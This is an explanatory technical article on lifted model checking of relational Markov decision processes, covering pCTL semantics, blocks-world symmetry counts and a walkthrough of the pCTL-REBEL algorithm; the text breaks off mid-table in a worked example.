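# Lifted model checking of relational Markov decision processes

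## Background: systems with objects, chance outcomes and probabilistic properties

Lifted model checking of relational Markov decision processes verifies probabilistic claims about systems that consist of many objects. Model checking takes a mathematical model of a system and a property written in a formal language, and computes the states of the model in which the property holds. Here the models describe objects and the relations between them, such as blocks stacked on blocks or boxes loaded onto trucks, and include actions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. "Lifted" means that the computation uses variables to treat objects in groups instead of one by one. A typical task is to find the arrangements of blocks from which a robot arm that sometimes misses its grip can get block a onto block b within ten moves with probability at least one half.

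The algorithm at the centre of the subject comes from Yang, Raskin and De Raedt (2021), in *Lifted Model Checking for Relational MDPs*. They named it pCTL-REBEL and, as far as they knew, it was the first of its kind. Their running example is the blocks world, an old toy problem from planning research. Two relations describe it: cl(X) means that block X is clear, with nothing on top of it, and on(X,Y) means that X sits directly on Y. Capital letters are variables and small letters are particular blocks. There is one action, move(A,B,C), which takes block A off block C and puts it on block B:

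- Before the move, these facts must hold: cl(A), cl(B), on(A,C).
- With probability 0.9 they give way to cl(A), cl(C), on(A,B).
- With probability 0.1 the move fails and nothing changes.

A block with no "on" fact of its own rests on the floor. The rule needs a fact on(A,C) before it applies, so as it stands it never lifts a block from the floor. (Yang and colleagues also write "fl" for the floor in one example, as a place where the arm can put a block down.)

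### Markov decision processes and the best achievable probability

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model in which an agent chooses actions and each action leads to next states with known probabilities. It consists of a set S of states, a set A(s) of available actions for each state s, and a function T, where T(s,a,s') is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. For each state s and each action a in A(s), these probabilities sum to 1 over all next states s'.

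These models treat choice and chance separately, and the choices need not be made by a robot. *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a set of lectures by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, who developed the model checker PRISM, lists other things that a modeller may prefer to leave as open choices because no probabilities for them are justified: the order in which parallel processes run, the behaviour of an unknown environment, and a delay known only to lie within some range. How useful a verified bound is depends partly on who or what makes the choices.

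A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The general definition is wider, since a policy may look at the whole history so far and may pick its action at random. Once someone fixes the policy, only chance remains, and every finite course of events has a definite probability, namely the product of the probabilities of its steps. The quantity that the algorithm computes is the largest probability that any policy can achieve. For a starting state s and a set G of goal states,

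$$P^{\max}(s \text{ reaches } G) = \sup_{\pi} P^{\pi}(s \text{ reaches } G),$$

where π ranges over all policies. In a finite MDP with no limit on the number of steps, a policy that looks only at the current state and never randomises does as well as any other. With a step limit, the best choice can also depend on how many steps are left.

Nobody needs to try out the policies one at a time. Value iteration finds the maximum by working outwards from the goal. Give every goal state the value 1 and every other state the value 0. Then update the other states again and again by the equation

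$$V_{t+1}(s) = \max_{a \in A(s)} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V_t(s'),$$

while the goal states keep the value 1. For each action, the sum is the average value of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities, and the maximum picks the best action. After k rounds, the value of s is exactly the largest probability of reaching the goal within k steps.

In a small example with four blocks, the goal is on(a,c). At the start, c is on a, a is on d, and b is alone on the floor. The clear blocks are c and b, so the only possible move puts c on b. In the resulting state, called the middle state, c is on b, a is still on d, and both a and c are clear. From there the arm can put a on c, which reaches the goal, or put c back on a, which undoes the first move. The arm can reach only these three states from this start, and their values develop as follows.

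| Steps allowed | Start | Middle | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.999 | 1 |

In the first round, the middle state has two actions to compare. Putting a on c yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and putting c back yields 0, so the middle state gets the larger value, 0.9. The start state still gets 0, because the goal is two moves away. In the second round, the start state gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81, the chance that two moves both succeed. In the third round, it gets 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.972, which allows for one failed attempt.

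If a property has a step limit, the procedure stops after that many rounds. Otherwise, it repeats until the values barely change, although deciding when it is safe to stop is harder than it looks.

### The language of properties: pCTL

Besides checking whether a system reaches a goal, one may want to check that a machine will, with probability above 0.95, give a warning before it shuts down, or that one block stays where it is while the arm rearranges others. Probabilistic computation tree logic (pCTL) can express such properties. Hansson and Jonsson published it in 1994 for Markov chains, which have chance outcomes but no choice of action, and later work extended it to MDPs.

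The language has two kinds of formula. A state formula φ is true or false in a state. A path formula ψ is true or false of a path, meaning one complete course of events. Yang and colleagues use a relational version, whose grammar is

$$\varphi ::= \text{true} \mid l \mid \neg l \mid \varphi \wedge \varphi \mid \varphi \vee \varphi \mid P_{\bowtie p}[\psi]$$

$$\psi ::= X\,\varphi \mid \varphi\; U^{\le k}\, \varphi \mid \varphi\; U\, \varphi$$

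Here l is a fact such as on(a,b) or cl(X), possibly with variables, p is a probability, k is a number of steps, and ⋈ stands for one of ≤, <, ≥ and >. The operators have these meanings:

- X φ ("next"): φ holds in the next state.
- φ₁ U^≤k φ₂ ("bounded until"): φ₂ comes true within k steps, and φ₁ holds in every state before that.
- φ₁ U φ₂ ("until"): the same without a limit on the number of steps.

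An until formula is true if φ₂ already holds in the first state, whether or not φ₁ does. F φ ("eventually φ") is short for "true until φ", and F^≤k φ adds a limit of k steps.

Four formulas from Yang and colleagues show how to read the notation aloud.

$$P_{\ge 0.9}[X\; cl(A)]$$

There is some block A which, under some policy, is clear after one step with probability at least 0.9.

$$P_{\ge 0.5}[F\; bin(b1, paris)]$$

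In the box world, a second test problem, trucks carry boxes between cities, and bin(B,C) means that box B is in city C. An example of a property in this problem is that, under some policy, box b1 eventually arrives in Paris with probability at least 0.5.

$$P_{\ge 0.5}[on(c,d)\; U^{\le 5}\, on(a,b)]$$

Under some policy, with probability at least 0.5, block a gets onto block b within five steps, and until then c stays on d.

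The fourth formula is nested, so it is easier to read from the inside out. Its innermost part is

$$\varphi_1 = P_{\ge 0.9}[X\; cl(e)],$$

which is true in states where block e can be clear one step later with probability at least 0.9. The next part,

$$\varphi_2 = P_{\ge 0.8}[\varphi_1\; U^{\le 2}\, on(c,d)],$$

is true in states from which c can get onto d within two steps, with probability at least 0.8, by passing only through states that satisfy φ₁. The whole formula is

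$$P_{\ge 0.5}[cl(a)\; U^{\le 4}\, (on(a,b) \wedge \varphi_2)].$$

It holds if, with probability at least 0.5, block a can stay clear until the system reaches, within four steps, a state that satisfies φ₂ and has a on b. Each P in the formula takes its own maximum over policies, so the formula can hold even if no single policy works for all three parts.

A variable in a formula means "there is some object", so cl(A) is true if some block is clear. This reading can mislead when the formula contains a negation. The formula ¬cl(A) is true if some block is covered, even if others are clear. It is true in a state with a on b, because b is covered, and false in a state whose only fact is cl(a), because no block is covered.

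### What "at least" and "at most" promise

In the relational language, every probability bound refers to the maximum probability over all policies. "At least p" therefore means that some policy achieves a probability of at least p, while "at most p" means that no policy exceeds p.

In the example with four blocks, the maximum probability of getting a onto c within three steps is 0.972 from the start state, so the formula

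$$P_{\ge 0.9}[F^{\le 3}\, on(a,c)]$$

is true there. But consider an arm that puts c back on a whenever it has the chance. It never reaches the goal at all, and the formula is still true, since it only claims that a good policy exists. With a limit of two steps the maximum is 0.81. The statement "at most 0.9 within two steps" is then true, and it covers every policy, the clumsy and the clever alike.

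The convention of Yang and colleagues departs from the standard semantics, set out by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in which a bound must hold for all policies. For an "at most" bound, the checker uses the maximum probability under both conventions. For an "at least" bound, the standard semantics uses the minimum instead, so the two conventions can give different answers. One of the small MDPs in the lectures by Kwiatkowska and colleagues has a state in which the system can either toss a fair coin, after which it stays at heads or tails for good, or try to return to its initial state, which works with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it where it was. From that state, a policy that tosses the coin eventually reaches tails or the initial state with probability 0.5, and a policy that keeps trying to return does so with probability 1. The claim that this probability is at least 0.8 is thus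 false under the standard convention and true under that of Yang and colleagues.

Both conventions are valid. If the choices belong to an agent whose policy is still to be designed, it makes sense to ask what the best policy can do. If they belong to an unpredictable environment, or to an agent whose policy is fixed but unknown, the minimum is more useful, because a good policy may exist without being the one followed. Anyone who moves a formula between PRISM and pCTL-REBEL has to check which convention applies.

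Many safety requirements survive the move, because they limit the chance of something bad. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the general equivalence: "with probability at least p, φ always holds" amounts to "with probability at most 1 − p, φ eventually fails". The requirement that block a stay off block c with probability at least 0.99, whatever the policy, thus becomes

$$P_{\le 0.01}[F\; on(a,c)],$$

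and the maximum is the right number to compute for it. A requirement that every policy eventually bring about something good fares worse. To state it through a maximum, one would have to bound the probability that the good thing never happens, and the relational language has no operator for "always" or "never" along a path.

### Rules with variables

An ordinary MDP requires a complete list of its states, which soon becomes unmanageable when objects can be rearranged. Ten blocks, for example, have more than 58 million arrangements. A relational MDP avoids this list by using sets of facts about objects as its states and rules with variables as its actions. Yang and colleagues attribute the idea to *Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens, 2001).

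Formally, a relational MDP consists of a vocabulary and a finite set of rules. The vocabulary fixes the relations (cl and on) and the objects, of which there may be infinitely many. Each rule belongs to an action and has the form

$$H_i \xleftarrow{\;p_i:\,\alpha\;} B,$$

which reads: if the facts B hold and the agent takes action α, then with probability $p_i$ the facts $H_i$ replace them. All the outcomes of one action share the same B, and their probabilities sum to 1. Every variable in an outcome must already occur in B, so an action cannot bring in an object that the precondition did not mention. The blocks world needs just two such lines, one for success and one for failure.

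Grounding turns these rules back into an ordinary MDP by replacing every variable with every possible object. A ground state is a complete list of the true facts about named objects, so that whatever is missing from the list is false. Yang and colleagues work through a state with five blocks,

{cl(a), cl(b), cl(d), on(a,c), on(d,e)}.

Setting A = a, B = b and C = c makes the precondition of the move match. If the move succeeds, cl(a), cl(b) and on(a,c) leave the list, and cl(a), cl(c) and on(a,b) enter it. The facts cl(d) and on(d,e) play no part and carry over. With probability 0.9, the next state is therefore

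{cl(a), cl(c), cl(d), on(a,b), on(d,e)}.

If the move fails, which happens with probability 0.1, the old state remains. Three other moves are possible from the same arrangement: a onto d, d onto a, and d onto b. Over all arrangements of five blocks, the single action move(A,B,C) has 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ground versions. With ten blocks it has 720.

The grounded MDP defines the semantics of a relational MDP. A relational formula is true in a ground state exactly when it is true in that state of the grounded MDP, so using variables does not change the probabilities. The established probabilistic model checkers PRISM and Storm also need the grounded model, because they cannot read the relational rules directly.

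### Abstract states and what they cover

Variables are useful in descriptions of states as well as in rules. An abstract state is a partial description with variables that stands for all the ground states matching it. Take

{cl(A), cl(C), on(A,B)},

which says that some clear block sits on another, and that there is a second clear block. With three blocks a, b and c, it covers six ground states:

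- {cl(a), cl(c), on(a,b)}
- {cl(a), cl(b), on(a,c)}
- {cl(b), cl(c), on(b,a)}
- {cl(b), cl(a), on(b,c)}
- {cl(c), cl(b), on(c,a)}
- {cl(c), cl(a), on(c,b)}

All six show the same picture, a pair of stacked blocks with a single block beside it, and differ only in which block is where. (These are the arrangements that real blocks can have. On paper one can also write down lists of facts in which, say, a block is clear and has another block on top of it.)

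A general description G subsumes a specific description D if one can replace the variables of G so that every fact in G appears in D. D may contain other facts. For example, {on(X,Y)} subsumes the five-block state above, either with X = a and Y = c or with X = d and Y = e. A description can also name objects, as in {on(a,b)}, which covers only states in which block a is on block b.

By convention, different terms in a description denote different objects. The description {cl(b), on(X,Y)} therefore implicitly includes the conditions X ≠ Y, X ≠ b and Y ≠ b. Without this convention, {cl(A), cl(C), on(A,B)} would also cover a tower of three blocks, because A and C could both stand for the top block, the only clear one. The description would then cover twelve states instead of six, and would no longer separate a tower from a pair with a single block beside it.

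The convention applies within one list of facts and stops there. In the formula

$$P_{\ge 0.7}[X\; cl(A)] \wedge P_{\ge 0.95}[F\; on(B,C)]$$

B and C must be different blocks, but A may be the same block as either of them.

### The task

Given a relational MDP and a pCTL formula, a lifted model checker must find a set of abstract states such that a ground state satisfies the formula if and only if at least one abstract state in the set subsumes it. The set must cover all the ground states that satisfy the formula and no others.

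A one-step property is small enough to solve by hand. For example, from which states can the arm get *a* onto *b* within one step with probability at least 0.9?

$$P_{\ge 0.9}[F^{\le 1}\, on(a,b)]$$

Either a is on b already, or the arm has to put it there in one move, and for that move both blocks must be clear and a must sit on some other block. The move succeeds with probability 0.9, which just meets the bound. Two abstract states therefore cover all the solutions:

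- {on(a,b)}
- {cl(a), cl(b), on(a,Z)}

The convention about different terms ensures that Z is neither a nor b. The argument does not depend on the number of blocks, so the same two lines are the answer for four blocks or four hundred. A ground model checker would have to build a new model and list the satisfying arrangements again for each number of blocks.

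## Why fewer cases remain when objects are interchangeable

Two abstract states were enough to answer the one-step question, whether there were four blocks or four hundred. This is possible partly because the blocks are interchangeable. Arrangements that differ only in which block is where have the same probabilities, so one arrangement can represent them all. Most blocks are also irrelevant to the property, so a description can leave them out. These two effects are easy to confuse because variables express both, but as objects are added, interchangeability slows the growth in the number of cases, while irrelevance can stop it.

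### How many arrangements there are

To count the arrangements of n blocks, put the blocks in a row, which has n! possible orders, and cut the row into k pieces. Each piece is a tower, read from top to bottom. The row has n − 1 gaps, and k pieces require k − 1 cuts. Because it does not matter where on the floor a tower stands, every arrangement turns up k! times. The total is therefore

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{n!}{k!}\binom{n-1}{k-1}.$$

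For three blocks, the terms are 6 for a single tower, 6 for a two-block tower beside a single block, and 1 for all three blocks on the floor. Helmert (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, lists all 13 arrangements and gives exact totals for up to 18 blocks. Five blocks have 501 arrangements, ten have 58,941,091 and fifteen have 65,573,803,186,921. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) gives an equivalent formula in its entry *Number of "sets of lists"*. Yang and colleagues credit their counts to Slaney and Thiébaux's *Blocks World Revisited* (2001).

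Other publications give different totals because they define a state differently. Linköping University's slides *Exploring and Searching the State Space* (2018) list 22, 125 and 866 states for three, four and five blocks. Their standard planning encoding also includes states in which the arm is holding a block. With three blocks, this adds nine states to the 13, because there are three choices for the held block and three arrangements of the other two.

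The totals also include arrangements that the arm cannot reach from a given start. In the earlier example with four blocks, the arm could reach only three of the 73 arrangements, but a model checker that has to find every satisfying state must still handle all 73.

### Arrangements that differ only in names

Suppose that a property names no particular block, as in "some block can become clear within two steps". Take any arrangement s and rename its blocks by some permutation f, which gives an arrangement f(s). Every move that is possible in s has a renamed counterpart in f(s), with the same probability of success and with a result that is again the renamed version of the original result. The goal holds in s exactly when it holds in f(s). Value iteration therefore gives both arrangements the same value at the start, and if they agree after t rounds, they agree after the next one:

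$$V_{t+1}(f(s)) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} T(f(s),f(a),f(s'))\,V_t(f(s')) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V_t(s') = V_{t+1}(s).$$

So the checker needs only one arrangement from each class of renamings. *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies* (2024) similarly proves that, for planning problems without chance, merging states with identical structure gives a faithful abstraction of the original problem.

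Without names, all that remains of an arrangement is the list of tower heights. These heights add up to n, so the classes correspond to the partitions of n, that is, the ways of writing n as a sum of positive whole numbers in which order does not matter. Five blocks have seven:

| Tower heights | Arrangements in the class |
|---|---|
| 5 | 120 |
| 4 + 1 | 120 |
| 3 + 2 | 120 |
| 3 + 1 + 1 | 60 |
| 2 + 2 + 1 | 60 |
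| 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 20 |
| 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 1 |

The number of arrangements in each class is 120, the number of ways to order five blocks, divided by the number of ways to shuffle towers of equal height. Together the classes contain all 501 arrangements. Ten blocks give 42 classes, one for each partition of ten. Fifteen blocks give 176 classes, compared with 66 trillion arrangements.

Yang and colleagues plot these partition numbers, as the minimum number of abstract states, beside the ground state counts. The comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the property they then use to time the model checkers requires block a to be on block b. Since this property names two blocks, a renaming that moves a or b can change whether the goal holds.

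### What it costs to name a block

If the property names a and b, only the other m = n − 2 blocks are interchangeable. Let p(r) be the number of partitions of r, with p(0) = 1. The classes fall into two groups.

- Blocks a and b stand in different towers. The unnamed blocks in those towers can go in four places: above a, below a, above b or below b. If r unnamed blocks stand in other towers, the remaining m − r can fill the four places in C(m − r + 3, 3) ways, where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. The r blocks elsewhere have p(r) patterns.
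- Blocks a and b stand in the same tower. Either may be the upper one, which gives a factor of 2. If i unnamed blocks share the tower, they go above both, between them or below both, in (i + 1)(i + 2)/2 ways. The m − i blocks elsewhere have p(m − i) patterns.

The number of classes is therefore

$$\sum_{r=0}^{m} p(r)\binom{m-r+3}{3} \;+\; \sum_{i=0}^{m} (i+1)(i+2)\,p(m-i).$$

With five blocks, m is 3. There are 20 + 10 + 8 + 3 = 41 classes with separate towers and 6 + 12 + 12 + 20 = 50 with a shared tower, for a total of 91 classes.

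| Blocks | Arrangements | Classes, no block named | Classes, a and b named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 3 | 13 |
| 4 | 73 | 5 | 38 |
| 5 | 501 | 7 | 91 |
| 10 | 58,941,091 | 42 | 2,084 |
| 15 | 65,573,803,186,921 | 176 | 19,439 |

With three blocks, the number of cases doesn't fall, because only one block is unnamed and there is no other unnamed block to swap it with. With ten blocks, there are 2,084 classes, which is about fifty times the partition count but still a tiny fraction of the 59 million states.

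The same counting works for any number of names. With ten blocks it gives:

| Named blocks | Classes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 42 |
| 1 | 284 |
| 2 | 2,084 |
| 4 | 94,231 |
| 5 | 534,039 |
| 6 | 2,570,556 |
| 8 | 29,667,722 |
| 9 or 10 | 58,941,091 |

Interchangeability does not reduce the number of cases once the property names nine of the ten blocks. The nested formula from the background section names five (a, b, c, d and e), so with ten blocks, more than half a million classes remain.

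Naming an object in the rules also distinguishes it from the others. If block g were slippery and the arm lifted it with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, the rules would have to mention g, and g would not be interchangeable with any other block. If every block had a different success rate, the last row of the table would apply for any property.

When a model consists of rules with variables, its symmetries are easy to find, because any permutation of the objects that leaves the named ones fixed is a symmetry. A program given only the grounded model has to search for them. According to *Homomorphisms and Embeddings of STRIPS Planning Models* (2024), finding a set of symmetries that generates all the others is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. The planner in *Taming Numbers and Durations in the Model Checking Integrated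 Planning System* (2011) starts from parameterised actions and treats a permutation as a symmetry if it preserves the current state, the goal and the operators. Because n objects have n! permutations, the planner tries only swaps of two objects, of which there are 45 for ten objects.

### Blocks that a description can leave out

Even 19,439 classes are far more than two lines, and the number keeps rising as blocks are added. The short answers come from irrelevance.

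The description {on(a,b)} covers every arrangement in which a is directly on b. Treating a and b as a single piece leaves n − 1 pieces to arrange, so with ten blocks the description covers 4,596,553 arrangements. Merging those that differ only in the names of the other eight blocks still leaves 187 classes, one for each pattern that these blocks can form around the pair. The description does not distinguish these patterns, because the goal has been reached in all of them, so it replaces 187 classes by one. With fifteen blocks, it replaces 1,263 classes by one. Because a partial description can cover many partitions at once, the partition number is not really a minimum.

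Objects can also be interchangeable without being irrelevant. In Gripper, a standard planning problem, a robot with two grippers has to carry n identical balls from one room to the next. Because the balls are identical, states can be grouped into classes by the robot's position, the number of balls still in the first room and the number in its grippers. *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies* counts 6n classes, compared with 2ⁿ⁺¹ ungrouped states in which the grippers are empty. With 20 balls, there are 120 classes and more than two million such states. The number of classes still grows by six with each additional ball.

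In the blocks world, by contrast, the number of blocks that matter depends on how far the property looks ahead. The one-step answer from the background section, {cl(a), cl(b), on(a,Z)}, adds one variable to the goal {on(a,b)}. If another block X sits on a, it has to go first, onto some clear block Y. Working one more step backwards therefore gives

{cl(X), cl(Y), cl(b), on(X,a), on(a,Z)},

with two more variables. A single move involves three blocks, so no backward step can add more than three variables. After k steps along one chain of moves, a description that began with a and b mentions at most 2 + 3k objects, however many blocks exist. For two steps this allows eight, and the description above needs five.

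The bound is larger when an action has several possible outcomes. To compute a probability, the algorithm of Yang and colleagues has to join a description of what must hold if the move succeeds with a description of what must hold if it fails. Both include the blocks that take part in the move, but their other blocks may differ, so if each description going into a round has u variables, a joint one can have up to 2u + 3. After k rounds the limit is 2 + 3(2ᵏ − 1) objects, which is 11 for two steps and 3,071 for ten. This is much larger than 2 + 3k, but it still does not depend on how many blocks exist.

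When the goal is to put block a on block b, the smaller bound is enough to describe the answer. A failed move changes nothing, and every move succeeds with the same probability, so the best policy follows a shortest plan and repeats any move that fails, which involves no new blocks.

The actual number can be far below either bound. Consider

$$P_{\ge 0.5}[F^{\le 10}\, on(a,b)].$$

The chance that at least nine out of ten moves succeed is about 0.74, and the chance that all ten succeed is about 0.35, so the formula is true exactly in the states from which a plan of at most nine moves exists. The last move puts a on b, which leaves eight moves to clear the blocks on top of a and b. If a and b are in different towers, the longest description mentions 12 blocks: a, b, the eight blocks on top of them, the block under a, and one clear block elsewhere on which to pile the blocks that are moved.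 If a and b are in the same tower, working through the cases also gives at most 12.

A complete answer for 12 blocks is therefore also complete for 13, or for a million. With fewer blocks the list is shorter, because different variables stand for different blocks and a description that mentions nine blocks can't match anything in a world of six. As blocks are added, more descriptions can match, until all of them can and the list stops growing.

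The work of computing the list can keep growing for longer, since the joint descriptions along the way may mention more than 12 blocks, but it too has a limit that does not depend on the number of blocks. Yang and colleagues did see their runtime level off on this property, which they attribute to the number of relational structures eventually saturating. The number that saturates is the number of structures that can make a difference within ten moves, not the partition numbers in their plot, which never stop growing.

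Without a step limit, the argument fails in the blocks world. A tower of any height may stand on top of block a, and with enough time the arm can take it down, so each height needs its own description and the list is infinite unless something else limits the number of blocks. In the box world without a road map, the list stays finite even with an unlimited horizon. To get box b1 to Paris, a truck drives to the city where the box is, loads it, drives to Paris and unloads it. These four actions involve at most five objects: the box, Paris, the truck, the city where the box is and the city where the truck starts. The argument depends on limiting how many objects a successful plan has to involve, and a step limit is one way to do that.

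### Roads between particular cities

Blocks are interchangeable even though on(a,c) is a fact about two particular blocks, because that fact is part of the state and is renamed along with the blocks. A road between two cities is part of the rules of the world and holds in every state, so any renaming of the cities must leave the road map unchanged.

Suppose a truck has to reach city p, there are three other cities, q, r and s, and a drive succeeds with probability 0.8, as in the box world of Yang and colleagues. If the truck can drive from any city to any other, its chance of reaching p within two steps is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 from each of the other three, so the single description "the truck is in some city other than p" covers all three cases.

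Suppose instead that the only roads are two-way roads between p and q, q and r, and r and s. The chance of reaching p within two steps is still 0.96 from q, but it falls to 0.64 from r, where both drives have to succeed, and to 0 from s, which is three drives away. The cities q, r and s are no longer interchangeable, so each is a separate case. Swapping q and r, for example, would turn the road between p and q into a road between p and r, which does not exist.

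Some maps still leave cities interchangeable. If p had a road to each of the other three and there were no other roads, q, r and s could change places. Irregular maps remove this freedom, and most real maps are irregular. Yang and colleagues print a map with seven cities, on which a box has to reach city0. Without roads, the other six cities could change places in 720 ways. Checking every pair shows that, with the printed roads, only city3 and city4 can be swapped, since both connect to city1, city5, city6 and each other. Their algorithm cannot use even this swap once the rules mention the cities by name, because their definition of indistinguishable states keeps every object in the rules fixed.

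A model checker can sometimes ignore cities on such a map, because a city too far from the goal cannot affect whether the goal is reached within a few steps. On the straight road above, it can ignore s when checking a two-step property. In the seven-city map, however, every city is within two drives of city0, so even for a short horizon the checker must consider each city individually by name.

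## The pCTL-REBEL algorithm step by step

pCTL-REBEL performs value iteration on abstract states instead of ground states. It starts from a description of the goal and works backwards one action per round. After k rounds it holds a list of abstract states, each with the largest probability of reaching the goal within k steps. Most of this machinery comes from earlier work on planning.

### From symbolic dynamic programming to pCTL-REBEL

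*Symbolic Dynamic Programming for First-Order MDPs* (Boutilier, Reiter and Price, 2001) showed how to run value iteration without listing the states or the actions. The method describes actions with chance outcomes in the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about change. It constructs logical formulas that divide the states into only as many groups as the values and the policy require. It finds these formulas by regression, working backwards from a description of some states to descriptions of the states from which one action can reach them.

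Three years later, Kersting, van Otterlo and De Raedt introduced REBEL in *Bellman goes Relational*. REBEL is a relational version of the update step in value iteration, named after the Bellman equation that defines the step. It represents the MDP in a constraint logic programming language and abstracts over actions as well as states. *Bellman goes Relational (extended abstract)* (van Otterlo, Kersting and De Raedt, 2004), a two-page version of the paper, adds that the set of objects may be infinite.

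REBEL looks for the policy with the highest expected reward. For each action, it averages $R + \gamma V_t(s')$ over the possible next states, where R is the reward for the step and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Yang and colleagues (preprint 2021, journal version 2022) drop R, set γ to 1 and give every goal state the value 1. This leaves the average of $V_t(s')$ alone, which is the update from the background section, and its values are probabilities. With discounting, they would not be. If γ were 0.95, a state two perfectly reliable moves from a goal would have a value of about 0.90, although the probability of reaching the goal is 1.

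REBEL handled only goals at which the process stops. To support the language of properties, pCTL-REBEL can also check "next" formulas, where the process has to take exactly one more step, and "until" formulas, which restrict the states on the way to the goal. For worlds with infinitely many objects, it also discards descriptions that mention more objects than a fixed state bound allows.

### Lists in which the first match decides

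The algorithm stores probabilities in an ordered list of rules. Each rule has the form "probability ← abstract state", and the value of a ground state is the probability in the first rule whose description subsumes it. For the goal {on(a,b)}, the initial list has two rules:

- 1.0 ← on(a,b)
- 0.0 ← ∅

The symbol ∅ is the empty description, which matches every state because it sets no conditions. States with a on b match both rules, but the first rule takes precedence, so they get 1. All other states get 0.

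Because the rules are ordered, the second rule does not have to state "a is not on b". Without the ordering, each description would have to exclude all the states that better descriptions cover, and the number of exclusions would grow with every round.

During a round, the algorithm also uses rules that include an action, written as "probability : action ← abstract state". Such a rule gives the probability of success if the agent starts in a matching state and takes that action first.

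### One round in pseudocode

Following the structure of the equation, each round computes the new values by finding the states before an action, summing over the action's outcomes, and then taking the maximum over actions. In the pseudocode below, V is the current list, S1 is the condition that must hold on the way to the goal (empty for "next" and "eventually"), and S2 is the goal.

```
OneRound(V, S1, S2):
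  All := empty list
  for each action:
    Q := empty list
    for each outcome of the action, with probability p:
      Partial := empty list
      for each rule  v <- D  in V:
        for each E in Regress(outcome, D, S1):
          add  p*v : action <- E  to Partial
      if this is the first outcome:
        Q := Partial
      else:
        Q := every most general common specialisation
             of a rule in Q and a rule in Partial,
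             with their two values added
    add Q to All
  sort All from the highest value to the lowest
  if the formula is an "until" formula:
    put  1.0 <- S2  at the top of All
  delete each rule whose description is subsumed
    by that of an earlier rule or of one with equal value
  remove the actions from the rules and return the list
```

The procedure Regress handles a single outcome. Let B be the precondition of the action and H the facts that replace B in this outcome.

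```
Regress(outcome, D, S1):
  for each way to match some facts of D (or none) with facts of H:
    E := B together with the facts of D that found no match
    require that these leftover facts differ
      from every fact in B and H
    for each most general common specialisation of E and S1:
      return it, unless it is impossible
        or mentions too many objects
```

Regress is based on the observation that if D holds after the action, each fact in D was either produced by the action or already true and not removed by it. The facts in H account for the first kind. The others must already appear in the earlier state, and they must differ from the facts in B so that the action does not remove them.

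Both procedures use the most general common specialisation of two descriptions. This is a description that both of them subsume and that adds no unnecessary conditions. There may be several. Yang and colleagues give the example of {cl(X)} and {on(Y,Z)}, which have two:

- {cl(X), on(X,Y)}: the clear block is the one that sits on another.
- {cl(X), on(Y,Z)}: the clear block is a third block.

Different terms in a description denote different objects, so a single description cannot cover both cases. (The clear block cannot be the lower block of the pair, since that block has something on top of it.) This convention causes much of the algorithm's case splitting.

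### A complete example: a on b after exactly one move

Yang and colleagues illustrate a round with the path formula

$$[X\; on(a,b)],$$

which asks how likely it is, under the best choice of move, that a is on b after exactly one step. The round starts from the two-rule list above.

We start with the outcome in which the move succeeds. Its new facts are cl(A), cl(C) and on(A,B), and on(A,B) matches the goal on(a,b) if A is a and B is b. The move must then have started from cl(a), cl(b) and on(a,Z). Alternatively, a was already on b and the arm moved some other block, which may have landed on a, come off a, or had nothing to do with a. These are three separate cases, again because different terms denote different objects. No other case is possible, because b is covered, so the arm can neither lift it nor put anything on it, and lifting a would take it off b.

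If the move fails, nothing changes, so a must already have been on b. The same three cases are possible, plus a fourth in which the arm tried to take a off b and failed.

Each case yields a partial rule, whose value is the probability of the outcome multiplied by the value of the resulting state. The catch-all rule 0.0 ← ∅ adds one more partial rule for each outcome. In the table, labels starting with 1 belong to success and those starting with 2 to failure.

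| Label | Value | Action | Description before the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 0.9 | move(a,b,Z) | cl(a), cl(b), on(a,Z) |
| 1b | 0.9 | move(X,a,Z) | cl(X), cl(a), on(X,Z), on(a,b) |
| 1c | 0.9 | move(X,Y,a) | cl(X), cl(Y), on(X,a), on(a,b) |
| 1d | 0.9 | move(X,Y,Z) | cl(X), cl(Y), on(X,Z), on(a,b) |
| 1e | 0.0 | move(X,Y,Z) | cl(X), cl(Y), on(X,Z) |
| 2a | 0.1 | move(a,Y,b) | cl(a), cl(Y), on(a,b) |
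| 2b | 0.1 | move(X,a,Z) | cl(X), cl(a), on(X,Z), on(a,b) |
| 2c | 0.1 | move(X,Y,a) | cl(X), cl(Y), on(X,a), on(a,b) |
| 2d | 0.1 | move(X,Y,Z) | cl(X), cl(Y), on(X,Z), on(a,b) |
| 2e | 0.0 | move(X,Y,Z) | cl(X), cl(Y), on(X,Z) |

None of these values is yet the probability of reaching the goal, because each covers only one of the two outcomes. The algorithm therefore pairs every success rule with every failure rule and adds their values. Both rules in a pair must describe the same move from the same state, which rules out 13 of the 25 pairs. For example, 1a cannot join 2a, because the first puts a on b and the second takes a off b. Twelve combined rules remain, sorted here by value:

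| Rule | Value | Action | Description | Made from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | move(X,a,Z) | cl(X), cl(a), on(X,Z), on(a,b) | 1b + 2b | kept |
| 2 | 1.0 | move(X,Y,a) | cl(X), cl(Y), on(X,a), on(a,b) | 1c + 2c | kept |
| 3 | 1.0 | move(X,Y,Z) | cl(X), cl(Y), on(X,Z), on(a,b) | 1d + 2d | kept |
| 4 | 0.9 | move(a,b,Z) | cl(a), cl(b), on(a,Z) | 1a + 2e | kept |
| 5 | 0.9 | move(X,a,Z) | as in rule 1 | 1b + 2e | deleted |
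| 6 | 0.9 | move(X,Y,a) | as in rule 2 | 1c + 2e | deleted |
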